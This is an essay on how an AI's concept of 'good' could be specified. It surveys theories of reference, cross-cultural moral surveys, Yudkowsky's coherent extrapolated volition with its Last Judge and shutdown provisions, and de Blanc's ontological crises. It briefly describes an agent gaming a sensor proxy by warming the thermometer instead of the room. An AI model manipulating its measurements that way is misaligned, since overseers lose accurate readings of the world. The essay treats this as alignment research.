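In another of his cases, someone on a planet like ours expects the remaining sexism, classism and racism in popular morality to fade. Then politicians who proudly express these values win high office, and it begins to seem that such values may have had the strongest influence on moral concepts throughout history. If they did, the causal theory implies that sexism, classism and racism are right. The account based on Millikan's work has the same implication if moral concepts survived because they helped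 to maintain oppressive hierarchies.

Boyd could reply that these influences are distortions, which is how he explains past disagreement about slavery. That explanation is reasonable for slavery, but a record of what caused people to say "good" does not show which causes were distortions. A designer who measured what had regulated the use of the word over several centuries of writing might well find a lot of prejudice, and would need some moral knowledge to know it should not count.

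In Hambly's case, a man called Simon unknowingly moves from Earth to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". After some time there, he thinks that James did what he ought to do. He remembers that John, back on Earth, also did what he ought to do, and concludes that each of them has done what he ought to do at least once. According to a causal theory, "ought" refers to different properties in the two premises, so Simon has made the same kind of mistake as someone who confuses a river bank with a bank that lends money. Hambly finds it very plausible that Simon has made no mistake.

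Simon would probably notice that people on the new planet apply "ought" to different things. But as Hambly says, people on Earth notice this about one another without concluding that they have different concepts.

### Reference magnetism

If "ought" keeps its referent when usage changes, something besides usage must keep it fixed. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson suggested in 2016 that this could be *reference magnetism*, David Lewis's idea that it is easier to refer to *elite* properties, which mark real divisions in nature, as green does and grue does not.

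Hambly explains the proposal with Dunaway and McPherson's toy theory. In this theory, each property gets one score for how well it fits people's use of a word and another for its eliteness, and the word refers to the property with the highest total. Here is an example with invented scores.

| Candidate property | Fit on Earth | Fit on Twin Earth | Eliteness | Total on Earth | Total on Twin Earth |
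|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising happiness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Following universal rules | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A more elite property | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

On both planets the word refers to the more elite property, so the inhabitants really disagree. If that property's eliteness score were only 0.2, its total would fall to 1.0 and the word would refer to a different property on each planet.

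To use the theory, a designer has to know the eliteness scores. Lewis thought a property is more elite if it has a shorter definition in terms of perfectly elite properties, which he took to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Measuring eliteness this way requires no knowledge of ethics, but a definition of maximising happiness in terms of physics might be infinitely long. Hambly also quotes Schroeter and Schroeter, who find it incredible that what we ought to do could depend on how many logical connectives such a definition needs.

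Dunaway and McPherson think we can recognise highly elite properties because credible disciplines use them, and that ethics may be one of those disciplines. They do not define eliteness in terms of physics. Hambly asks what would make ethics credible. Perhaps moral properties help to explain other facts, as when injustice makes a society unstable. But Michael Rubin points out that this explanation could work equally well on both planets even if injustice were a different property on each, since a grossly unequal society is likely to be unjust by both Kantian and utilitarian standards. If ethics is instead credible because moral properties explain moral facts, the designer again needs the best normative theory.

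In the example, the elite property also fits people's usage less well than the property that each planet's inhabitants have in mind. Hambly worries about theories that let a word refer to something other than what speakers use it to communicate. An AI that aimed at the elite property would sometimes do things that people on both planets call bad. It might be right, but its designers would struggle to tell whether it was right or malfunctioning.

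### Good knives and good people

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for one property that all good things share. Freiman develops a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Geach, who distinguished two kinds of adjective. A gold doubloon is both gold and a doubloon. But if Antigone is a big ant, it does not follow that she is big, because she is big only for an ant. Geach called adjectives like "gold" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive. He argued that "good" is attributive, so we have to know what a knife is before we can know what makes a knife good.

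Whether a thing is good can depend on which noun we use for it. Freiman quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who says that a dying cactus may be a good present for a detestable mother-in-law but cannot be a good cactus.

Freiman uses this to answer the Moral Twin Earth argument. On his Aristotelian view, a good human being is one who functions well as a human being. If humans have the same characteristic functions on Earth and Twin Earth, "good human being" refers to the same thing on both, whatever the inhabitants believe. Someone who thinks good human beings are those who maximise happiness may be mistaken, like a zoologist who thinks good lions have dull claws. If Twin Earthlings were more like rational worker ants, the phrase would refer to something different there, but Freiman finds this no more troubling than the fact that a good lion differs from a good elephant.

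The point matters for a specification in primes because GOOD alone does not specify which kind of thing sets the standard. NSM allows sentences such as "something good happens", but Geach thought that words like "thing" and "event" are too empty to supply a standard. He even denied that we can sensibly speak of a good thing to happen. That is hard to believe, since people easily understand "something good happened to her", where the person it happened to helps to supply the standard. His objection works better against "it is good if someone does this", which leaves the standard open.

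To make a good knife, a designer needs to know only what people use knives for. It is harder to say what makes a good human being. Freiman leaves open what the characteristic human functions are, and says that Aristotelians have offered many different accounts. Biology alone seems unlikely to settle which account is right. People characteristically share food and look after their children, but they also take revenge and favour their relatives, and we can't say which of these are part of functioning well without some idea of what is good.

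A designer also cannot avoid the problem by choosing a kind with a clearer function, such as an assistant, because a burglar's assistant fulfils that function by being good at helping with burglaries.

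## Whether speakers' judgments fix what GOOD refers to

Causal theories of reference tend to leave a designer needing to know what is good in order to find out what GOOD refers to. It is easier to find out what people *think* is good, so perhaps their judgments settle the matter:

"good" applies to a thing if and only if speakers judge the thing to be good.

The claim that GOOD refers to whatever speakers judge to be good would be useless as a definition, since GOOD occurs on both sides. It works better as an account of reference, because a researcher can record what people call good without having any view about what is good. But it implies that a whole society could never be wrong about what is good. If nearly everyone approved of slavery, slavery would be good, and the first person to object to it would have misapplied the word. Philosophers who like the idea therefore appeal to the judgments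 people would make if they knew more or thought harder. How far those judgments must differ from people's actual ones depends on how much people already agree.

### Where people agree

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from anthropology. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world, and noted each time a paragraph presented one of the seven as morally good or bad. Of 962 such observations, 961 presented the behaviour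 as good. The exception was a remark that people on Chuuk, in Micronesia, admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated by others.

This result is striking, but the coding rules made approval easy to find, since a mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted. The evidence was also patchy. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, but of dividing disputed resources in only 9. They think the low figure is partly due to their strict definition, which left out general praise of sharing.

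In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. A description of what "the Kurds" or "the Hopi" believe can easily leave out people like these, so agreement between societies may hide much disagreement within them.

People also seem to agree roughly about which offences are worse. Curry and colleagues cite an older survey in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found general agreement on how to rank various antisocial acts and how severely to punish them.

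The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues had earlier asked teenage boys in more than twenty language communities to rate common nouns on scales between pairs of opposites. A dimension running from good to bad explained more of the variation in the ratings than any other. This is good evidence that people everywhere sort things into better and worse, but they could all do so while disagreeing about which things are better.

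In *On Folk Conceptions of Mind, Agency and Morality*, Wierzbicka (2006) proposes that people everywhere think that people can do good things and bad things, and adds that people in different places think about this in different ways. *Universal 2016*, an entry in the University of Konstanz's archive of claims about all languages, records her similar hypothesis that every language can describe some feelings as good and some as bad.

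Wierzbicka's universal is probably true, but it settles very little. In the earlier case of four acts, BAD had 16 possible extensions. Suppose those four acts were the only things people could do, and each was either good or bad. If people are right that they can do both good and bad things, BAD must cover at least one act but not all four, which leaves 14 possible extensions.

### What people call "immoral"

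A well-known study seems to show that Chinese and Western people disagree even about killing. In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked 609 students to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she ...". Canadians and Australians often mentioned killing, but students in mainland China almost never did. The researchers then gave 26 of the most common examples to 480 other students, who classed each as "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 per cent called spitting in the street immoral, and only 42 per cent called killing a person immoral. Among the Western students, the figures were 11 and 81 per cent.

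But the other 58 per cent in Beijing still called killing wrong. They chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", which in Chinese also includes a phrase meaning "not good". In a third study, Buchtel and colleagues asked Americans and mainland Chinese how harmful and how uncivilized the 26 acts were. The two groups largely agreed about harm (a correlation of 0.80), but while harm predicted which acts Americans called immoral, incivility was the better predictor for the Chinese.

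So the disagreement may be mostly about what a word means. In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked people for examples of immoral acts and of uncultured ones. In Chinese, seven of the ten most common examples of *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", were also among the ten most common examples of *bu wenming*, "uncultured". In American English, the two lists shared only stealing. *Bu daode* therefore doesn't seem to mean quite what "immoral" means.

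This supports NSM's advice to ask such questions using GOOD and BAD. A designer who surveyed people in Beijing using the dictionary translation of "immoral" could easily conclude that they object more to spitting than to murder.

### Accidents, distance and authority

Other disagreements are harder to blame on translation. Suppose a woman takes a neighbour's bag home from the market because she thinks it is hers. Many Western readers will think this is much less bad than stealing it. In *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and in two Western ones the same questions about such matters. They found that the importance of intentions varied substantially, and that in some cases intentions made no difference. According to Medical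 Xpress (2016), every society took some account of intentions and circumstances, and the two Western societies gave them the most weight. The researchers suggest that the pattern in industrialized societies may be a fairly recent cultural development.

People who seem to ignore intentions may be answering a different question. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that the same people understand that the couple meant no harm. They argue that Malagasy people consider both who is to blame and what incest would mean for society. The primes can express this difference, since "something bad happened" and "this person did something bad" are separate sentences. A survey that asked about both might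 find less disagreement than one that asked only how bad the act was.

People's judgments also change with their own situation. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemn an act less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approve of it. If judgments fix what BAD covers, we need to know whether a distant massacre is as bad as people nearby think or as bad as we think. Choosing the judgment of the people nearby because they know more about it already ranks some judgments above others.

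### Cases where good things conflict

People can agree that a kind of act is good and still disagree about what to do. Curry and colleagues found respect for property nearly everywhere, but who could own what varied considerably, and in some places people could own each other. The two villages that disagree about the beam would both add to the total of positive observations, because the man's neighbours in the north respect his property and everyone in the south divides a disputed resource.

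The method also could not measure how societies rank the seven values when the values conflict. The researchers had the impression that some societies put family before the group and others did the reverse, and that in some the duty to take revenge outweighed the wish to keep the peace.

Different rankings can make it impossible to combine people's judgments even when everyone agrees about what is good. Suppose a woman has enough money to help her brother, repair the village sea wall or repay a stranger, but not more than one of these. Three societies think all three uses are good, but they rank them differently:

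- the first prefers the brother to the wall and the wall to the stranger;
- the second prefers the wall to the stranger and the stranger to the brother;
- the third prefers the stranger to the brother and the brother to the wall.

Two of the three societies prefer the brother to the wall, two prefer the wall to the stranger, and two prefer the stranger to the brother. Whatever the woman does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in the eighteenth century.

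Evidence about conflicts comes mostly from dilemmas in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes a comparison of three such dilemmas in 42 countries. In every country, people ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but people in Eastern countries were significantly less willing to accept a sacrifice than those in Western ones. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (2021) reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, so the difference is not simply that Western individuals calculate and everyone else follows tradition.

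The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, had a similar result. Its website asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it could not spare everyone, and collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to save more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries well.

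A shared ordering is useful to a designer, but it isn't enough to decide when a car should swerve. The designer also needs to know at what point sacrifices stop being acceptable, and the countries differ on that.

Some of these differences might not be disagreements. Curry and colleagues expect societies to give more weight to whichever kinds of cooperation matter most in their circumstances. If timber is scarce in the southern village and plentiful in the northern one, each rule might be good in its own village. The villagers might agree about this if they judged under improved conditions, in which they knew more about each other.

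### Lewis on what we would value

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of value on judgments, or at least attitudes, of this kind. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper that first appeared in 1989, gives a schematic definition:

*x* is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value *x* under ideal conditions.

The definition is incomplete until someone explains what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. If valuing a thing meant judging it to be good, the definition would be circular. Lewis's answer was that to value something is to want to want it. A woman trying to quit smoking wants a cigarette, but she doesn't want to want one, so she doesn't value smoking. This answer also helps with two of the events in the earlier test of the network method. Many people who want revenge would rather not want it, and many who dread having a tooth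 filled would prefer not to dread it.

Lewis takes the ideal conditions to be those of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance. Before we decide whether we value a life of fame, for example, we should imagine as vividly and completely as we can what it would be like. This takes more than knowing the facts, since someone can know the statistics about loneliness without knowing what it is like to be lonely.

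Moore directed his open question argument at a definition very similar to Lewis's condition, but the argument does not apply if that condition only fixes what GOOD refers to.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal from AI safety, resembles Lewis's theory but idealizes people much further. It recommends that a superintelligent AI first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is for box B.

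Most cases are less clear than Fred's, so Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can go wrong or become doubtful:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Perhaps the AI can say only that there is a 30 per cent chance you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. You won't want the banana if you get it, and you will complain if you don't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. You would readily agree to a short-distance wish, but a long-distance one would be incomprehensible to you.

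Wishes *cohere* when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about, although he already had doubts about building such rules into the first version.

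It might be enough for the AI to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something, without predicting each person exactly. This leaves open whether any existing system could make such predictions.

This may not be a theory of what GOOD refers to. Yudkowsky says that humanity's extrapolated volition has no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. But he also says that all he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer". These remarks are compatible if one person's extrapolated volition is the standard for what that person should believe, and combining everybody's is a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own values on the world. On that reading, only the extrapolation of a single person's volition resembles Lewis's theory.

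### Stating the ideal conditions without GOOD

If the ideal conditions are those in which people judge well, idealization achieves nothing, because we would have to know what good judgment is before we could use it to find out what is good. We can test for this circularity by trying to state the conditions with primes such as KNOW, THINK and WANT, and without "good", "better" or "right". "Wise" and "reasonable" fail if, as seems probable, an explication of either needs "this person thinks well", which uses GOOD.

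In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives a later version of the proposal, which adds the condition that people would have better self-control. The table shows how the test applies to this condition and the earlier ones.

| Condition | Can we state it without GOOD? |
|---|---|
| Lewis: full imaginative acquaintance | Yes. People imagine in detail what the thing would be like. |
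| Yudkowsky: knew more | Yes. People know more true things. |
| Yudkowsky: thought faster | Yes, if it means having more time to think. |
| Yudkowsky: were more the people they wished they were | Yes. The condition uses what people want to be. |
| Yudkowsky: had grown up further together | Only partly. Someone has to choose which influences to include. |
| Yudkowsky: had better self-control | Yes, after rewording. People do what they have decided to do. |

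Of the conditions in Yudkowsky's extrapolation, growing up together works least well, because people can make each other crueller as well as kinder. Yudkowsky wants to include the social forces that contribute to "niceness", and thinks some influences may not be worth extrapolating. If programmers decide which influences to leave out, they are using their own view of what is good. He thinks people's extrapolated volitions should decide instead.

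That answer can sound circular too, since it uses the results of an extrapolation to decide how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky replies that we can extrapolate in steps. We first ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, because we can't ask what a wiser you would choose until we know what "wiser" means. We then imagine you becoming wiser by that definition, ask again, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. This isn't circular because each step uses only what the previous one supplied.

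We may still rely on GOOD when we choose which hypothetical conditions to start from. We could also ask in simple words what people would want if they were drunk or had grown up in a cult. We presumably prefer "knew more" because we think it leads to better judgments. The defender can reasonably reply that when Fred opens box A and finds it empty, he will wish he had chosen the other box, and he doesn't need a theory of value to do so. People often withdraw their judgments on learning that they had the facts wrong, so idealizing their knowledge extends something they already do.

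The reply is less convincing for conditions that change people's feelings. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) mentions a related theory by Roderick Firth, on which what matters is how an "ideal observer" would react. Firth's observer is dispassionate, among other things. Describing the observer this way avoids the word "good", but a person from a culture of honour might think that nobody can judge an insult properly without feeling some anger. Yudkowsky sees the difficulty. If we extrapolated people's compassion and left out their hatred, he asks, where did we get the idea that we should keep compassion? He would settle this by each person's wish to be a better person.

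On the whole, the charge that the definitions are circular fails, but a weaker objection remains, which is that the result may depend on the conditions we start from, and the definitions don't tell us which starting conditions are correct. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points might lead to different final answers, each satisfactory by its own standards, and says he would not mind as long as humanity ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". But judging whether a place is nice requires a standard of what is good, and each final answer would come with its own standard.

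### Whose judgments count

Lewis and Yudkowsky both need to explain who counts as "we" or "humankind". Yudkowsky would start with everyone now alive, and he defends this with a thought experiment. Suppose terrorists were about to build a superintelligent AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. We would want them to consider what they would think if they knew more, and to include the rest of the world, rather than rely on their own convictions. They would give us the same advice, so we should follow it.

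This is a good argument against letting programmers impose their own values, but it doesn't show who belongs in the group. A six-month-old baby has no opinion about growing up, and Yudkowsky worries that extrapolating only what is in the baby's mind now might not produce a human adult. He would let everyone's combined extrapolated volitions decide how to treat infants and whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say in that decision. He admits that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision".

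He also considers the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might support a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. If the majority's ideal judgments fixed what GOOD refers to, such a rule would be good. Most of us would conclude from this that the theory was wrong.

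When a correspondent objected that some rights should not depend on a vote, Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, because nobody has recorded them anywhere else. He may be right, but even if we can find out that torture is bad only by consulting people's judgments, those judgments might not be what makes it bad. His practical safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the AI but not change its plans. However, the Last Judge has not been idealized. Yudkowsky points out that many people in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, so a shocked judge might be seeing either a disaster or moral progress.

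### If ideal judges still disagree

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect extrapolated volitions to agree more than actual ones. Some disputes depend on factual mistakes, which knowledge would correct, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out because groups hate each other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. But a wish for everyone to do well does not include a view about who should keep the beam.

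The two villages already agree about the facts, so knowing more might not help much, though growing up together might. *Multicultural Interactions Decrease the Tendency to View Any Act as Unambiguously Wrong* (2025) suggests that contact with other cultures makes people less ready to condemn. The villagers might therefore become less certain that the other side is wrong, but this would not give them a shared rule about timber.

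If ideal judges disagree, a dispositional theorist can say that different things are good relative to different groups, which was roughly Lewis's view. GOOD then has no single extension, and a designer has to choose a group. Smith, in his contribution to the 1989 symposium, points out that a dispositional theory is also compatible with an error theory, on which no moral judgments are true. If calling something good implies that all ideal judges would favour it, and they never all favour the same things, then nothing is good, and no action would satisfy an AI's instruction to do good things.

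Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing that humanity wants in his sense. He would let programmers try a few reasonable ways of extrapolating people's volitions, such as looking further ahead or taking the steps in another order, but not keep trying until they liked the answer. He suggests a limit of three attempts, which he calculates would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. If the volitions still did not cohere, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than force an answer.

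This is sensible advice about a machine that could take over the world, but doing nothing is not always neutral. If the AI found no coherent wish about the beam and left things as they were, the man would keep it, as the northern villagers think he should.

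## What happens to GOOD when a model of the world changes

Ideal judges are supposed to know more than we do, but people who learn more sometimes discover that what they cared about does not exist, or that it was several different things. Someone who wants their grandmother's ghost to be at peace, and then learns there are no ghosts, no longer knows what would count as getting what they wanted. An AI that improves its model of the world could have the same problem with any value its designers stated in terms of the old model.

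### De Blanc's method for translating values

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms. The region is as warm as before, but the goal is now undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

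The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and readings are only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, an agent that wants a thermometer to show 20 degrees can warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

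His own method translates the goal from the old model to the new one, where both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For the old model, a matrix T₀ˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *x*, and a matrix A₀ gives the probability of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ do the same for the new model. The translation has three steps.

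1. The programmers give every state *o* of the old model a utility, U(*o*).
2. The agent finds a mapping φ that turns each state *s* of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one.
3. It values *s* by the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it: U₁(*s*) = Σₒ φ(*o* | *s*) U(*o*).

Everything depends on how the agent chooses φ. De Blanc wants the choice to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly identical it should nearly do so. He therefore adds a mapping in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair of mappings that best lets each model do the other's work. To predict an action's result in the new model, for example, the agent can translate the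 current state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. In symbols, the agent minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences. It measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first, and is zero when they are the same.

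De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this mapping:

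| Square in the new corridor | Square in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with roughly equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

The right end is an easy case, because both corridors have one and the agent can see it. Suppose the programmers had wanted the agent to stand on the third square of the old corridor. With the same mapping, the fourth square of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and the middle square gets about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if the programmers wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so nobody had to record which one mattered.

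De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. A more serious limit is that it uses only the models' structure. Suppose the old model distinguishes a patient who is in pain from one who only acts as if in pain, and the distinction makes no difference to anything the agent can observe or predict. Swapping the two states in φ then leaves the score unchanged, so the score can't be used to identify which state the programmers thought was bad.

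### A person run as software

GOOD has no definition that a new physics could overturn, but a specification rarely uses GOOD alone. It uses frames such as "something good happened to someone", and SOMEONE, BODY, DIE and WANT are also primes. If a new model changes what counts as SOMEONE, it changes which events are good or bad for someone, even if the AI's concept GOOD stays the same.

Suppose Ana is dying, and a clinic scans her brain in a way that destroys it. The clinic then runs a program built from the scan. The program has Ana's memories and tells her sister that it is Ana. A year later a technician deletes it to free storage.

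An AI has to judge the clinic's and the technician's actions by a rule written in primes: "It is very bad if someone dies because someone else did something." It could apply this rule in at least four ways.

| How the AI applies the primes | The scan | The deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The program is not SOMEONE | Ana dies | Nobody dies |
| The program is SOMEONE, and is Ana | Nobody dies | Ana dies |
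| The program is SOMEONE, but is not Ana | Ana dies | Someone else dies |
| The program is Ana, but people DIE when their BODY does | Ana dies | Nobody dies |

Under the rule, what the clinic does is bad on three of these readings and what the technician does is bad on two, although BAD covers exactly the same kinds of event on all of them. The last reading fits the common belief that the dead still think and feel. People who believe this can't take DIE to mean that the person is gone. The last reading also differs from the one on which the program is nobody. If the AI has another rule, "It is bad if something bad happens to someone", that rule could protect Ana from the technician on the last reading, but not if the program is nobody, because there would be no one to protect.

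A linguist could exclude some readings by adding a line such as "this someone has a body". The usual test of an explication would not show whether the line belongs there. Native speakers have only ever applied these words to people with bodies, and all of those uses fit the explication with or without the line. A linguist who added it would therefore be deciding how to treat programs like Ana's.

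The clinic could also start the program twice. If both copies are Ana, they are the same person, yet something good can happen to one and not the other. Nothing like this could happen in the model of the world in which people learned to use SOMEONE.

De Blanc's method would choose a reading, but the choice would depend on which instruments the AI happens to have, and the program's moral importance surely doesn't depend on that. For example, an old model might have two states, Ana alive (utility 1) and Ana dead (utility 0), and a new model might add a third, in which the program is running. If the AI knows Ana only through text messages, the third state looks like Ana alive. If it knows her only through a heart monitor, the third state looks like Ana dead. With both sources, φ might assign the third state to "alive" with probability 0.6, and the AI would then value the program 60 per cent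 as much as a living person.

Nobody can copy a person yet, but existing software raises part of the problem. In *Dialogue*, a 2026 exchange about whether there is a natural abstraction of good, the AI safety researcher davidad says that a language model does not fit the usual division into inanimate objects and sentient beings. NSM draws a similar division between SOMETHING and SOMEONE, and it has no prime for anything in between.

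### Values about things in people's own models

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, described a more general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. People don't directly sense most of what they care about. They infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from what they see and hear, so in statistical terms these are *latent variables* in their models of the world. People care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. I want strangers to be happy, including strangers I will never hear of, and merely convincing me that they are happy would not give me what I want.

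Wentworth illustrates the difference with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. Mass graves appear only in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks the worlds with those pictures low. The AI may conclude from these rankings that people want genocides to go unreported.

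To do better, the AI has to aim at the thing itself, so it needs to know what in its own model corresponds to the variable in the person's model. Sometimes nothing does, as with ghosts. If the AI then plans with the human model, its predictions will be wrong wherever that model is wrong. If it plans with its own, the variables that people care about may not be defined. Wentworth thinks, however, that many of these variables correspond to something real. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees resemble one another and that it can learn about the rest by examining one.

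People already cope with this problem. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may go on caring about their grandmother's memory, or about how she felt before she died, or may simply stop worrying. De Blanc proposes studying how people reinterpret their values, so that an AI could do the same. That seems a better source than structure alone, but different people would reinterpret their concern for ghosts differently, and some would later regret how they did it. If the AI should copy only the revisions that people make well, we need GOOD to identify them, which is circular. Yudkowsky's method of extrapolating in steps might avoid this circularity, as long as people's answers eventually stop changing.

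Sometimes a new model of the world separates things that the old one treated as the same. A value stated in the old terms can then extend to the new ones in several natural ways that conflict. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this *model splintering*. He gives the example of "honour", a concept that has broken up into several more specific ideas, so it is unclear how someone who valued honour should now feel about each of them.

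SOMEONE splinters in the same way. A living human body, a person's memories and the ability to hold a conversation can occur in eight combinations. Before computers, people had met all four combinations that include a human body, and all four are SOMEONE. Most adults have all three features, newborn babies have only the body, some people with amnesia lack the memories, and some people who remember everything cannot communicate. People had also met stones, which have none of the features and are not SOMEONE. The other three combinations are a stored scan that nobody is running, an ordinary chatbot, and the program that claims to be Ana. Each of these may or may not count as SOMEONE, which gives 2³ = 8 rules for applying the word that agree about every earlier case.

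Armstrong thinks that an AI should look for such disagreements, and become more cautious or ask people when it finds them. It would need only a way to handle each change as it comes, not a perfect theory of what SOMEONE means in every possible universe. This is sensible and would work well when people know the answer and the AI doesn't. Armstrong distinguishes such cases from those in which the human preference is also undefined, where asking is not enough. Ana's case is probably one of the latter, because her sister and the technician may give different answers and neither has earlier experience to draw on.

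### When two models must share a concept

If different minds tend to form the same concepts, an AI's new model will probably still contain most of what people care about. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, summarises this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. There is a fair amount of evidence for some convergence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every conceivable meaning. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on different languages represent sentences similarly, and suggests that people do too because their environments are alike. For instance, many cultures have similar families, and so may share some concept of a parent. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent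 Representations in Transducers* (2026) finds that most results show some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, but that its extent is unclear.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that convergence is guaranteed under three conditions. In the theorem, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and X₁ and X₂ are two parts of it, such as the gas at opposite ends of a container. Each uses a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, to explain what the two parts have in common.

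- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, learning about X₁ gives us no further information about X₂. This has to hold for both Λᴬ and Λᴮ.
- *Redundancy*: we can work out Λᴬ from either part alone, so Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a *natural latent*.

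Temperature is their standard example. It is redundant because, in a gas at equilibrium, a thermometer at either end of the container gives the same reading. It mediates because, once we know the temperature, the exact movements of the molecules at one end give no further information about those at the other. Bob may have a very different theory of gases, but his latent has to account for everything the two ends share, including the temperature, so it must contain the temperature. The theorem holds in the other direction because Bob is free to use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds for both choices, she has to be able to compute her latent from either part.

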